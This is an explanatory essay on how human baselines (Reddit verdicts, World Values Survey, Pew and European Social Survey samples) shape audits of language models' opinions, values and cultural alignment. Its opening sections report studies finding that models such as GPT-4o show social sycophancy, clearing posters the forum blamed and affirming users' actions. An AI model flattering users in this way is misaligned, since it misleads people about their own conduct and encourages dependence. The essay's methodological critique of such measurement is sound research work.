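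Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers treat this as evidence of social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a user's actions or self-image. The human baseline is 0% only because the set contains no post whose top comment cleared the poster. Every disagreement with the top comment therefore counts as leniency, and even a coin flip would clear about 50% of the posters.

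*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a more balanced set, with 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it cleared them. When eight models had to answer with only a verdict, they cleared 44% of the posters the top comment had blamed and blamed 25% of those it had cleared. The models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o cleared 52% of the blamed posters and blamed only 5% of the others, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared 18% and blamed 47%.

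From these rates one can work out how often a model would blame the poster in a set with any other mix:

blame rate = s × (1 − c) + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of posts in which the forum blamed the poster, c is the share of those blamed posters whom the model clears, and b is the share of posters cleared by the forum whom the model blames. The signed gap is the model's blame rate minus s. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted 372,850 comments with the verdict "you're the asshole" and 717,006 with "not the asshole", which gives a realistic value for s of about 34%.

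| Posts in the set | Forum's blame rate | GPT-4o's gap | Gemini's gap | Average gap of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed posters only | 100% | −52 points | −18 points | −44 points |
| Half blamed, half cleared | 50% | −24 points | +15 points | −10 points |
| Same mix as the forum's comments | 34% | −15 points | +25 points | +1 point |

The last row assumes that posts divide in the same proportion as comments and that the models' error rates stay the same. When the sample includes only posters the forum blamed, every model looks too lenient. In the balanced set, three of the eight models blame posters more often than the forum does, and with the forum's own mix the average gap almost disappears. The claim that models in general are more forgiving than the forum therefore depends on how the researchers chose the posts, though the result for GPT-4o does not, since it is lenient in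 all three rows.

There is still good reason to worry about blamed posters in particular, since a model does people a disservice if it tells them they behaved well when they didn't. Cheng and colleagues also found evidence of excessive affirmation in 3,027 general requests for advice, which they did not select by verdict. Human answers endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 47% more. In a separate experiment that did not rely on Reddit's verdicts, people discussed a conflict of their own with either an affirming or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who used the affirming version came away more convinced that they were in the right. All the models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current assistants.

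Using the forum as a baseline also makes its tone the standard. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human comments from the forum to be more receptive to the poster's point of view while keeping their conclusions, and the rewritten comments scored higher on social sycophancy. Measures of validation and indirectness can therefore make a model look sycophantic partly because the Reddit commenters it is compared with are blunt. The bare verdicts in the table avoid this problem.

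### Whose verdicts they are

Little is known about the people whose comments and votes decide the forum's verdict. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures for Reddit as a whole, in which 71% of users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal against 19% conservative. Those figures are a decade old and may not describe this forum. *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021) found that, among posts whose author states a gender, more were written by women than by men.

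Most posters do not state their age and gender. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) could identify both in only 15.6% of posts. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) had to infer commenters' age and gender from posts they had written themselves. People who only vote leave no such clues, although their votes decide which comment appears first.

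A top comment also hides disagreement. It gives the same verdict whether 95% or 55% of commenters share it, so "the forum blamed the poster" does not always mean there was a consensus. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) counted the verdicts in comments instead of votes, partly because votes tend to go to the verdict that is already winning.

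Their experiment suggests that commenters may influence one another too. They put 135 dilemmas from the forum to 2,159 adults, who gave a verdict and then had a chance to revise it. Among people who saw how the forum had divided, 15.9% of responses changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% among those who did not. Forum users can read earlier comments before posting, so a thousand comments may contain much less information than a thousand independent answers.

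Chen and colleagues' participants are closer to a survey sample than Reddit's users are, but they were paid volunteers fluent in English, not a representative sample of any country. The analysis also concerns how people revise their verdicts, not whether the public agrees with the forum. To test that, researchers could show the posts from the sycophancy studies to a representative sample. If the public cleared 20% of the posters whom the forum blamed, the models, which cleared 51%, would be 31 points too lenient by the public's standard, instead of 51. The gap would disappear only if the public cleared about half of them. So differences between the forum and the public could easily change the size of the finding, but they would have to be extreme to reverse it for these posts.

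### What curated text can and cannot represent

Curated text can offer things that a survey cannot. The collector may know who wrote it, and the writers can explain their reasons at length and raise subjects that surveys leave out. In the interviews with Indian mothers that Friedman and colleagues analysed, some of the reasons for giving a newborn cow's milk were that colostrum might cause fever or vomiting and that women might not know its benefits. An assistant that advises new mothers should be able to respond to both reasons.

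Full arguments need careful reading, though. The interviewers asked why a woman might choose one kind of milk over the other, so a mother could describe a belief she did not hold. Friedman and colleagues warn against attributing the values their tool extracts from a text to its writer or speaker.

The main weakness of curated text is that it usually has no sampling frame, a list or procedure that gives each member of the target population a known chance of selection. A margin of error for the population depends on those chances. For a result of 51% from 2,000 posts, the usual formula gives a margin of about two points either way, but that margin applies at most to similar posts from the same forum. It does not cover the difference between Reddit's users and everyone else, and collecting 200,000 posts would not reduce that difference.

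A curated collection can still be a useful baseline if its documentation shows what it represents. Gururangan and colleagues ask developers to record the criteria for selecting text and the reasons for using each source, even if the only reason is that the text was easy to get. For a baseline, the record should name the source and state the selection rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it. "Posts from r/AmITheAsshole" is too vague because the table above shows how much depends on whether the top comment blamed the poster. The record should also state what the collector knows about the authors, how the collector knows it, and how many authors remain unidentified. On a forum, this means separate entries for posters, commenters and voters.

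Dates matter because opinions change, and because a model may have seen older posts and their verdicts in training. A forum baseline needs two dates, one for the posts and one for the verdicts, since later votes can change which comment is on top. Finally, the documentation should state whether each author, document or comment has equal weight, and what share of the collection comes from each source or has each verdict. With those shares, a reader can recalculate the gap for a different mix.

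## Comparison with national survey samples

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which is usually not true of curated text. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2024) states that the survey project, which has run since 1981, prefers a full probability sample of each country's adults. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, so the sample can include people who never write online.

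The simplest formula for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number interviewed. In Japan in 2019, 81% of 1,353 adults gave the same answer to one of the questions, so the margin is about 2.1 percentage points either way. The World Database of Happiness's *European/World Values Survey* (2021) records that this was a multi-stage cluster sample, so the true margin is wider. Researchers pick areas at random and then people within them, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. This multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews per area and ρ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. With ten interviews per area and a ρ of 0.05, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

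Surveys also use weights to correct known imbalances. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each respondent under 30 gets a weight of 2. People who refuse an interview may still differ from people of the same age who accept. These weights can't correct for that difference, and the margin of error doesn't account for it. Still, unlike a text corpus, a survey can support a claim such as "this model is 10 points above Japanese adults in 2019".

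### The two main survey programmes

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered more than 60 countries and 80,000 people. Its questions range from family and religion to corruption and the death penalty, and many appear in every wave. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) explain in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that the project translates the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language.

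The Pew Research Center runs surveys in the United States and a separate Global Attitudes series abroad. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a review of research on aligning models with human values, reports that the Global Attitudes series has 2,203 questions on topics such as religion, politics and technology. The review also reports that Durmus and colleagues (2023) combined the two programmes into a single test and found that models' answers favoured the opinions of people in the United States, Europe and South America. Tao and colleagues (2024) later tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT and found that telling a model which country to answer for reduced its bias but did not remove it.

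### An audit of individualism

A more recent audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), used the World Values Survey to judge advice instead of questionnaire answers. It presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a student wants to leave a degree course that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. In another, a woman's husband expects her to give up her career.

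The supposed users came from ten countries. For nine of them, each model received each dilemma in three versions: in the country's language, in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. That makes 28 versions of each of the ten dilemmas for three models, or 840 replies.

Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. He matched each dilemma to a survey question and converted the country's average answer to the same 1-to-5 scale. The gap is the advice score minus the survey score, so a positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the country's average answer.

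The average gap was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table gives the results for seven of the countries, averaged over the three models. The first two columns are averages of the audit's published scores, and some gaps differ by a hundredth because of rounding.

| Country | Advice score | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
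| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as having the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil have larger gaps than India. Japan is the only one of the ten countries with a negative gap.

The advice to Nigerian and Japanese users was similar, at 3.91 and 3.68. One country's survey score is below both figures and the other's is above both, so whether the advice appears too individualist or too collectivist depends on which country's score it is compared with. If the two survey scores were swapped, the advice to Japanese users would be 1.63 points too individualist and the advice to Nigerian users would be 0.20 points too collectivist.

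Japan's gap is negative mainly because its survey score is so high. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training text, but a stereotype specific to Japan is not needed to explain it. The models did become more collectivist when a Japanese prompt named Japan, by 0.27 points, but they shifted further when the prompt named Nigeria (0.40), China (0.45) or Mexico (0.53).

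### What the survey scores measure

The gap is the score a language model gave to a piece of advice minus a survey average. This subtraction only makes sense if a 4 means the same thing on both scales, and the audit gives no evidence that it does. The dilemmas also favor the individual. The woman whose husband wants her at home has already said, "I do not want to give up my career." A Nigerian friend might well encourage her to keep it, even if most Nigerians express traditional views to an interviewer. A fairer baseline would be advice on the same dilemmas from people in each country, scored by the same two judges.

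There is a more basic problem with the survey questions themselves. The audit identifies them by number, and four of its five labels do not match IHSN's list of wave 7 questions:

| Number | Topic according to the audit | Topic in the wave 7 list |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
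| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The survey does ask about divorce, but in Q185. The wrong numbers would be harmless if Jeripity Venkata had used the right data, and for Q45 it is possible to check. People could answer that greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), that they wouldn't mind (2) or that it would be a bad thing (3). From IHSN's counts, the average answer was 1.100 in Nigeria, 1.564 in the United States and 2.794 in Japan. The audit's "divorce" scores for Nigeria and Japan are 1.00 and 5.00. Stretching the scale so that these two countries sit at its ends gives the United States

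1 + 4 × (1.564 − 1.100) / (2.794 − 1.100) = 2.10

which is exactly the audit's "divorce" score for Americans. So the audit seems to have compared advice about marriage with attitudes to authority. The match covers only one question, and the data for the other three may be correct. If they aren't, the largest gap for any topic, +1.85 for a woman's career after marriage, comes from a comparison with people's confidence in universities.

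The paper describes the scale as running from the lowest to the highest possible answer, but the calculation shows that for Q45 it runs from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring country. No advice can score above 5, so a country placed at 5 can never have a positive gap. Japan is at 5 for four of the ten dilemmas. If the scale for Q45 used the possible answers, Japan would be at 4.59 and its average gap would change from −0.43 to about −0.35, so this choice alone does not make the gap negative.

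Some of the audit's results do not depend on the survey. When prompts named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The judges knew each user's country, but this seems to have had little effect on their scores. The Nigerian and American sets both included the same ten English prompts with no country in them, and the replies scored 4.17 and 4.23 respectively. The audit is decent evidence that these models give fairly individualist advice on these ten dilemmas, but it does not reliably show how far that advice departs from what people in each country believe.

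### Putting the same questions to models and people

Asking a model the survey's own questions removes part of this problem. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how justifiable 13 actions are on a scale from 1 to 10. It used the original wording in each country's interview languages and weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews in each language. In Nigeria, 55% of the interviews were in English and the rest in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, so an English-only comparison would leave out almost half the sample.

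The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. But it was stricter than people in most countries about cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and wrongly claiming benefits, and it answered near the bottom of the scale in almost every language. On these questions, using a different country as the baseline therefore usually changes the size of the gap but not its direction.

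In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from the World Values Survey and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures. Some prompts named a cultural perspective to answer from, and others did not. They collected 332,640 responses in total, according to the 2025 preprint. The models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance.

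Japan is among the closest countries in this study, and in the individualism audit it is the exception in the direction of its gap. The two results are compatible because closeness depends only on the size of a gap. Japan's gap of −0.43 is the second smallest in the audit in absolute size, after Mexico's +0.17. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because the audit's figures have the problems described above.

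Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models from different developers behaved much alike. *The Economist* found more variation when it gave the World Values Survey to 25 models in June 2026. According to the investor Tunguz, most of the models favoured self-expression over material security, but they differed surprisingly widely from one another.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of the prompt's language. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, naming a culture moved the answers towards that country's values more than translating the prompt did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that doing both worked better than naming the culture alone. When models had to answer as a Chinese person, switching the prompt from English to Chinese raised their average alignment score with China from 0.836 to 0.859, and the equivalent switch to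 German raised the score with Germany from 0.861 to 0.877.

The elicitation method may explain the difference. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had the models pick one answer, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu had them estimate what percentage of respondents would choose each option. Estimating percentages is closer to predicting a poll, and a prompt in Chinese may indicate whose poll to predict. With either method, a comparison with a country depends on the prompt's language and whether the prompt names the country.

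### The date of the survey

Opinions change, so describing a baseline as "Nigerians" is incomplete without the survey date. The Nigerian interviews for wave 7 took place between 19 December 2017 and 26 January 2018, about eight years before the individualism audit. Suppose support for some policy rose by one point a year over that period. A model 5 points above the survey result would then be 3 points below the public at the time of the audit.

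Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested whether the survey's date matters by comparing GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with wave 5 (2005–2009), wave 6 (2010–2014) and wave 7 on 75 questions that appeared in all three. Both models matched wave 7 best. The researchers suggest this is because the people who rate answers during post-training are alive today, and because recent years have produced more online text.

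The comparison covers only countries that the models already matched about as well as an average of all countries did. If the researchers picked those countries using wave 7 data, as in the rest of their study, that choice could favour wave 7. The result also provides little evidence about countries such as Egypt and Myanmar, which the models match poorly.

Some opinions change slowly. On the question about respect for authority, the Japanese average was 2.73 in IHSN's data for 2010 and 2.79 in 2019, on a scale from 1 to 3. A model whose information about Japan dated from 2010 would hardly be out of date on this question. This counts against the audit's explanation of its Japanese result, because Japan's "divorce" score seems to be based on this question.

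An audit should give the interview dates for each country, not just the wave number. Within wave 7, the American interviews date from 2017 and the Japanese ones from 2019. The project planned wave 8 for 2024 to 2026, and switching to it could change the gap between a model and the survey sample even if the model stayed the same.

### Averages for the whole world

Auditors who want a single baseline for humanity have to decide how much weight to give each country. The World Values Survey's data files include several sets of weights, including one that gives every country the same total weight and one that weights each country in proportion to its population.

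The question about respect for authority shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In Nigeria, 0.8% of people thought greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, compared with 12.1% in the United States and 80.6% in Japan. These percentages don't apply the survey's weights, but they are good enough for an illustration. The last column compares each average with a hypothetical model that gives this answer 26% of the time.

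| What counts equally | Average share | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | 31% | −5 points |
| Each respondent | 27% | −1 point |
| Each adult | 25% | +1 point |
| Each person of any age | 21% | +5 points |

The last two rows assume rounded populations of 220 million in Nigeria (about 110 million adults), 335 million in the United States (about 260 million adults) and 125 million in Japan (about 105 million adults). Every row uses the same model and interviews, yet the model is either 5 points below "the world" or 5 points above it.

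Weighting countries equally makes an Icelander count thousands of times more than an Indian. Weighting by population gives a few surveys great influence, because China and India have more than a third of the world's people. Pooling the respondents is the hardest choice to defend, because each survey's weight then depends on its sample size. Under any weighting, the average may not represent anyone's views. In the example, no country is near 31%, and a national average can hide similar divisions within a country.

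Using a world average as the baseline can also reverse the conclusion about a single country. DeepSeek-R1's alignment score with Chile was 0.895, its second highest for any country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared this with the score of an "average human" baseline, built from the survey's countries. The baseline was closer to Chile than the model was, so they classed the model as under-aligned with Chile. They do not state how they weighted the countries, and a different weighting could change which countries count as under-aligned.

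### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries assumes measurement invariance, which means that people with the same view give the same answer wherever they live. A simple model of a survey answer shows what can go wrong:

answer = τ + λ × view + noise

Here τ is how high people tend to answer regardless of their view, and λ is how strongly their view affects their answer. If τ is higher in one country, perhaps because people there avoid disagreeing with an interviewer, that country's average will be higher even if people in both countries hold the same views. Comparing averages is safe only if τ and λ are the same in both countries.

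The 80-point difference between Japan and Nigeria on respect for authority could be partly due to people understanding the question differently. If the Japanese wording brings to mind officials with power, and the Nigerian wordings bring to mind parents and elders, the two populations are answering different questions. Careful translation reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because the countries' institutions differ too. Researchers can check for the problem by asking several questions on the same topic. If the two countries differ far more on one question than on the others, people in each country probably understand that question differently.

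The objection weakens findings of small gaps more than findings of large ones. If differences in wording and answering habits could shift a country's score by half a point on the individualism audit's scale, Nigeria's gap of +1.85 would keep its sign, but Mexico's +0.17 and Japan's −0.43 could both reverse. An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing two models against the same country's answers, since the baseline then cancels out.

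Invariance must also hold between people and the model, which is harder to check. When gpt-4o-mini answers that cheating on taxes is never justifiable, it may be because its developers trained it not to endorse crimes. People have different reasons to misstate their views, especially to an interviewer in their home. If some respondents hid their tolerance of tax cheating, the gap between the model and the public is larger than Vicario and colleagues measured.

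### Models that have seen the results

The results of the World Values Survey are free to download, and thousands of publications use them, so a model may have been trained on the answers. If it states the right percentages for Germany, it may be recalling a table, and a high alignment score would be weak evidence of the values it expresses in conversation.

How much it matters that a model can recall survey results depends on the task. It is a serious concern when a researcher names a country and asks for percentages, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu did in part of their study. It is less serious when the prompt names no country, because the model has no particular table to recall. It matters least for advice, because a model could reproduce Nigerians' survey answers exactly and still encourage a Nigerian student to leave a degree course.

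The scores give some reason to doubt that models mainly reproduce memorised survey results. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar and 0.90 with the United States, even though the wave 7 results for all three countries are equally public. But the prompts did not name a country, and other writing about the survey probably discusses American results more often. Memorisation might also contribute to the better match with wave 7, although the earlier waves' results have been public for longer.

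A cleaner test would use interviews whose results came out after the model's training data ended. Wave 8 could provide these for current models if auditors run their tests before the results enter the next training corpus. Until then, auditors can reword the questions and check whether the model's answers still match people's answers. A model that recalls a table should do much worse on the new wording, while one that has learned something general about a country's opinions should do about as well as before. Auditors would also need to ask people the reworded questions, because rewording can change human answers too.

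## Comparison with demographic groups

A model can match a national average and still differ widely from some groups within the country. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of a country's adults, and 20% of its members favour a policy, compared with 80% of other adults. The national figure is then 77%. A model that favours the policy in 77% of its answers matches the national figure but is 57 points above the minority's.

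Researchers can find such gaps by using each group as a separate baseline. But no model can match every group. If 20% of one group and 80% of another give a particular answer, a model's distances from the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points. Unequal scores on a single question are therefore unavoidable, and poor scores for the same groups across many questions are more informative.

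### Sixty groups of Americans

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced the method. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, dropped the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then calculated the alignment score between this distribution and the answers of the American public, and did the same for 60 groups based on characteristics such as age, income, religion and political views.

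All 60 demographic groups were closer to the public than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and a good education. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the people OpenAI hired to give feedback, who were mostly young and college-educated. AI21's post-trained model behaved much like the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift.

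OpenAI's choice of workers is a weaker explanation for the results on age. Almost none of the workers were 65 or older, and the post-trained models matched people of that age poorly, but so did the base models, which had not learned from the workers. Something else, perhaps who writes online, must account for at least part of the mismatch. Every model also matched widowed people, Mormons and frequent worshippers poorly.

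One post-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% probability to a single option. Its answers almost always expressed approval of Joe Biden, whereas real Democrats disagree about him. An auditor who compared only the most common answers, rather than the full distributions, would wrongly conclude that the model represented Democrats very well. The best-matched group also varied by topic, with the model's answers being liberal on most subjects but closer to those of conservatives on religion.

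The researchers also asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group in the prompt. The improvement was similar for every group, so the groups with the lowest scores still scored lower than the others.

### Fifteen characteristics in 30 countries

The nine models date from 2023 or earlier. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested ten newer commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its baseline was the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The paper used 47 questions about values and opinions, on subjects such as trust, climate change, gay rights and gender equality, to compare the models with people grouped by country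 and by 15 socio-demographic characteristics.

Each model received every question 20 times in English, and its most common answer counted as its position. This hides a lot of variation in some models. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time on only 15% of the questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. The main analysis excludes eight questions that at least one model refused all 20 times, including one that asked respondents to place themselves between left and right.

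For each person and each question, the score is

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

Wightman and colleagues averaged this score over the questions and then over the people in a group. On a question with five options, an answer one step from the model's scores 0.8. Answers at opposite ends of the scale score 0.2 instead of 0, because the formula divides the distance between answers by the number of options, not by the largest possible distance. These scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of Santurkar and colleagues.

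Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare groups across models, the researchers subtracted each model's overall average from its score for each group, then averaged the differences over the ten models. The last column below converts these differences into steps on a five-option scale, although many of the questions had six or eleven options.

| People compared, better matched first | Difference in score | Steps on a five-option scale |
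|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.0896 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

Scores rose with income and education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. White-collar workers tended to score higher than others, and unemployed people tended to score lower. Religious people scored lower than non-religious people, and Muslims had the lowest score of any socio-demographic group, at 0.035 below average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views may explain the religious differences, since several questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

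Some results don't fit the pattern of models matching privileged people best. People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in any other type of area, at 0.0145 above average. People who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both scored well. Older people scored well with some models but not others, so the poor match with Americans over 65 may not apply to newer models or to Europe.

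The pattern for income and education is more convincing because it also appeared in OpenAI's older post-trained models, with different questions and on another continent. But the differences are small, and they are unsigned, so we can't tell whether poorer people are, for instance, to the left or the right of the models on taxes.

### Why a group can score well

A group's score depends on how much its members agree with one another, as well as on how close their answers are to the model's. In the following example, a model answers 4 on a five-option scale.

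| The group's answers | Group's average | Model's signed gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Half choose 3 and half choose 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everyone chooses 3 | 3 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Half choose 1 and half choose 5 | 3 | +1 | 0.6 |

The group split between 3 and 5 gets the same score as the group that unanimously chooses 3, even though only the unanimous group differs from the model on average. The group split between 1 and 5 has the same average as the unanimous group but a lower score, because its members disagree. The score therefore cannot show whether a model is far from a group's typical view or the group has no typical view.

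Squaring the distances separates the two:

average of (answer − model)² = (group's average − model)² + variance of the group's answers

For the four groups, the right-hand side is 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 4. The first term measures the distance from the group's average, and the second measures disagreement within the group. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so the squared score works best alongside the original score.

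A model that chooses the middle of the scale also matches people with moderate answers better than people with extreme ones. If it answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who choose 2 or 4 score 0.8, while people who choose 1 or 5 score 0.6. If poorer people expressed their opinions more strongly than richer people, a model that always chose the middle option would match richer people better, even though it took no position on any question.

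Wightman and colleagues tested whether groups' habits of choosing moderate or extreme options explained the results, using an artificial model that always answers at the exact midpoint. Its scores differed between groups, but the pattern could not explain the main results. These habits may still matter for some groups, most of all when the model being compared also favours middle options. The paper's main text lists Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 as such models, but its appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7.

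The midpoint test can't distinguish strong agreement from deep division. A group that unanimously chooses 5 and a group split between 1 and 5 both score 0.6 against the midpoint. The entropy of a group's answers, or how evenly they spread over the options, can also affect the group's ranking, so group scores need to be compared with chance too.

### Country and demographics together

Sweden and Bulgaria differ more than any two groups defined by a single socio-demographic characteristic. This may be because their populations have different mixes of education, income and religion. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix. For example, they gave more weight to Bulgarians whose characteristics were rare in Bulgaria but common in the whole sample.

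The differences between countries hardly shrank after reweighting. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. But the reweighting did not fully equalise religious denomination, which had the widest gap of the 15 characteristics, so religion could explain some of the remaining difference between countries.

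The researchers also tried to predict each person's alignment score from country, from the 15 characteristics, and from both. The table gives the share of the variation between individuals that each prediction explained, across the ten models.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8%, and 15% to 22% for eight of the models |
| The 15 characteristics alone | About as much as country alone, or less |
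| Both | 27.8% to 42.8% |

Country and demographic characteristics each help explain how far a person's values are from a model's. Together they explained the most variation, 42.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7. Country alone explained at most 22% for that model, so the demographic characteristics added at least 20 percentage points. More than half of the variation was still unexplained, so two people of the same nationality, age, education and religion can be at very different distances from a model.

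The relative importance of country and socio-demographic characteristics depends on which questions are used. In a separate analysis, Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions from a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which respondents read descriptions of people with particular values, such as someone who wants to be rich, and say how similar they are to each person. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, country now explained much less than the socio-demographic characteristics did. The full set also includes practical questions, such as whether European unification should go further, and answers to these may depend more on a country's politics and media.

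### The dispute over national values

Social scientists disagree about how much nations shape values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and reject strong claims that culture determines values. People across countries consistently gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values seemed well suited to measuring culture as something its members share. Wightman and colleagues summarise Fischer and Schwartz's view as being that values vary much more within countries than between them.

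Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit of culture in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals do not count against this approach. Averaging over many people removes random variation and reveals a country's central tendency, which they compare to a gravitational field acting on the people who live there.

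The facts that each side emphasises can both be true, because the averages of two countries can differ clearly even when nationality is a poor guide to an individual's values. Suppose 10% of the variation in some value lies between countries and 90% lies within them, and the averages of two countries differ by 0.32 standard deviations. If you pick one person at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country will score higher only about 59% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. But if you average 1,000 people from each, the difference is more than seven times its standard error, so it is easy to detect.

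For an auditor, the choice depends partly on what the baseline is for. Fischer and Schwartz's results are a reason to look at groups within countries when the aim is to find out whether a model suits its users. Akaliyski and colleagues' argument supports using the national average when the aim is to compare a model with a society's shared norms. Their argument also counts against pooling a group across borders, because a baseline of "European Muslims", for example, would combine people from societies with different norms.

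Wightman and colleagues conclude that their results support both sides. The results are only indirect evidence, because they concern closeness to a model, not values themselves. Comparing country with 15 characteristics also differs from comparing variation between countries with variation within them. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, where country mattered most, about 72% of the variation was between people in the same country. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's view, while the national differences that remained after reweighting fit the view of Akaliyski and colleagues. Comparing groups within each country is a sensible compromise if the samples are large enough.

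### Small groups and chosen categories

Survey samples of demographic groups are often too small for a reliable comparison. The European Social Survey interviewed 1,230 people in Sweden, so a group that makes up 5% of the sample has about 60 members. The simple formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 13 points either way on an evenly divided question. Splitting the group by sex and into three age bands leaves about ten people in each part, with a margin of about 31 points. Testing many groups also produces false positives. With 60 groups and the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to differ from the public by chance even if none really did.

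Wightman and colleagues looked for intersecting groups by letting their predictions depend on combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and unemployed. This improved the predictions only slightly for nearly all the models, so large intersecting groups with unexpected scores are probably rare, but small ones could easily go unnoticed. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and a group with 1% of the respondents scores 0.05 lower than its members' separate characteristics would predict. This difference is about as large as the gap between Protestants and Muslims, but identifying the group would explain only another 0.4% of the variation.

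The auditor also decides how to divide people into groups. Wightman and colleagues count the Balkans as a Western immigration background but exclude Russia and Turkey. Someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, which would change both groups' scores. Groups also leave out people whose answers are missing. About 21% of respondents have no recorded income and 12% have no recorded occupation, so a baseline for "poor Europeans" represents only those who stated their income.

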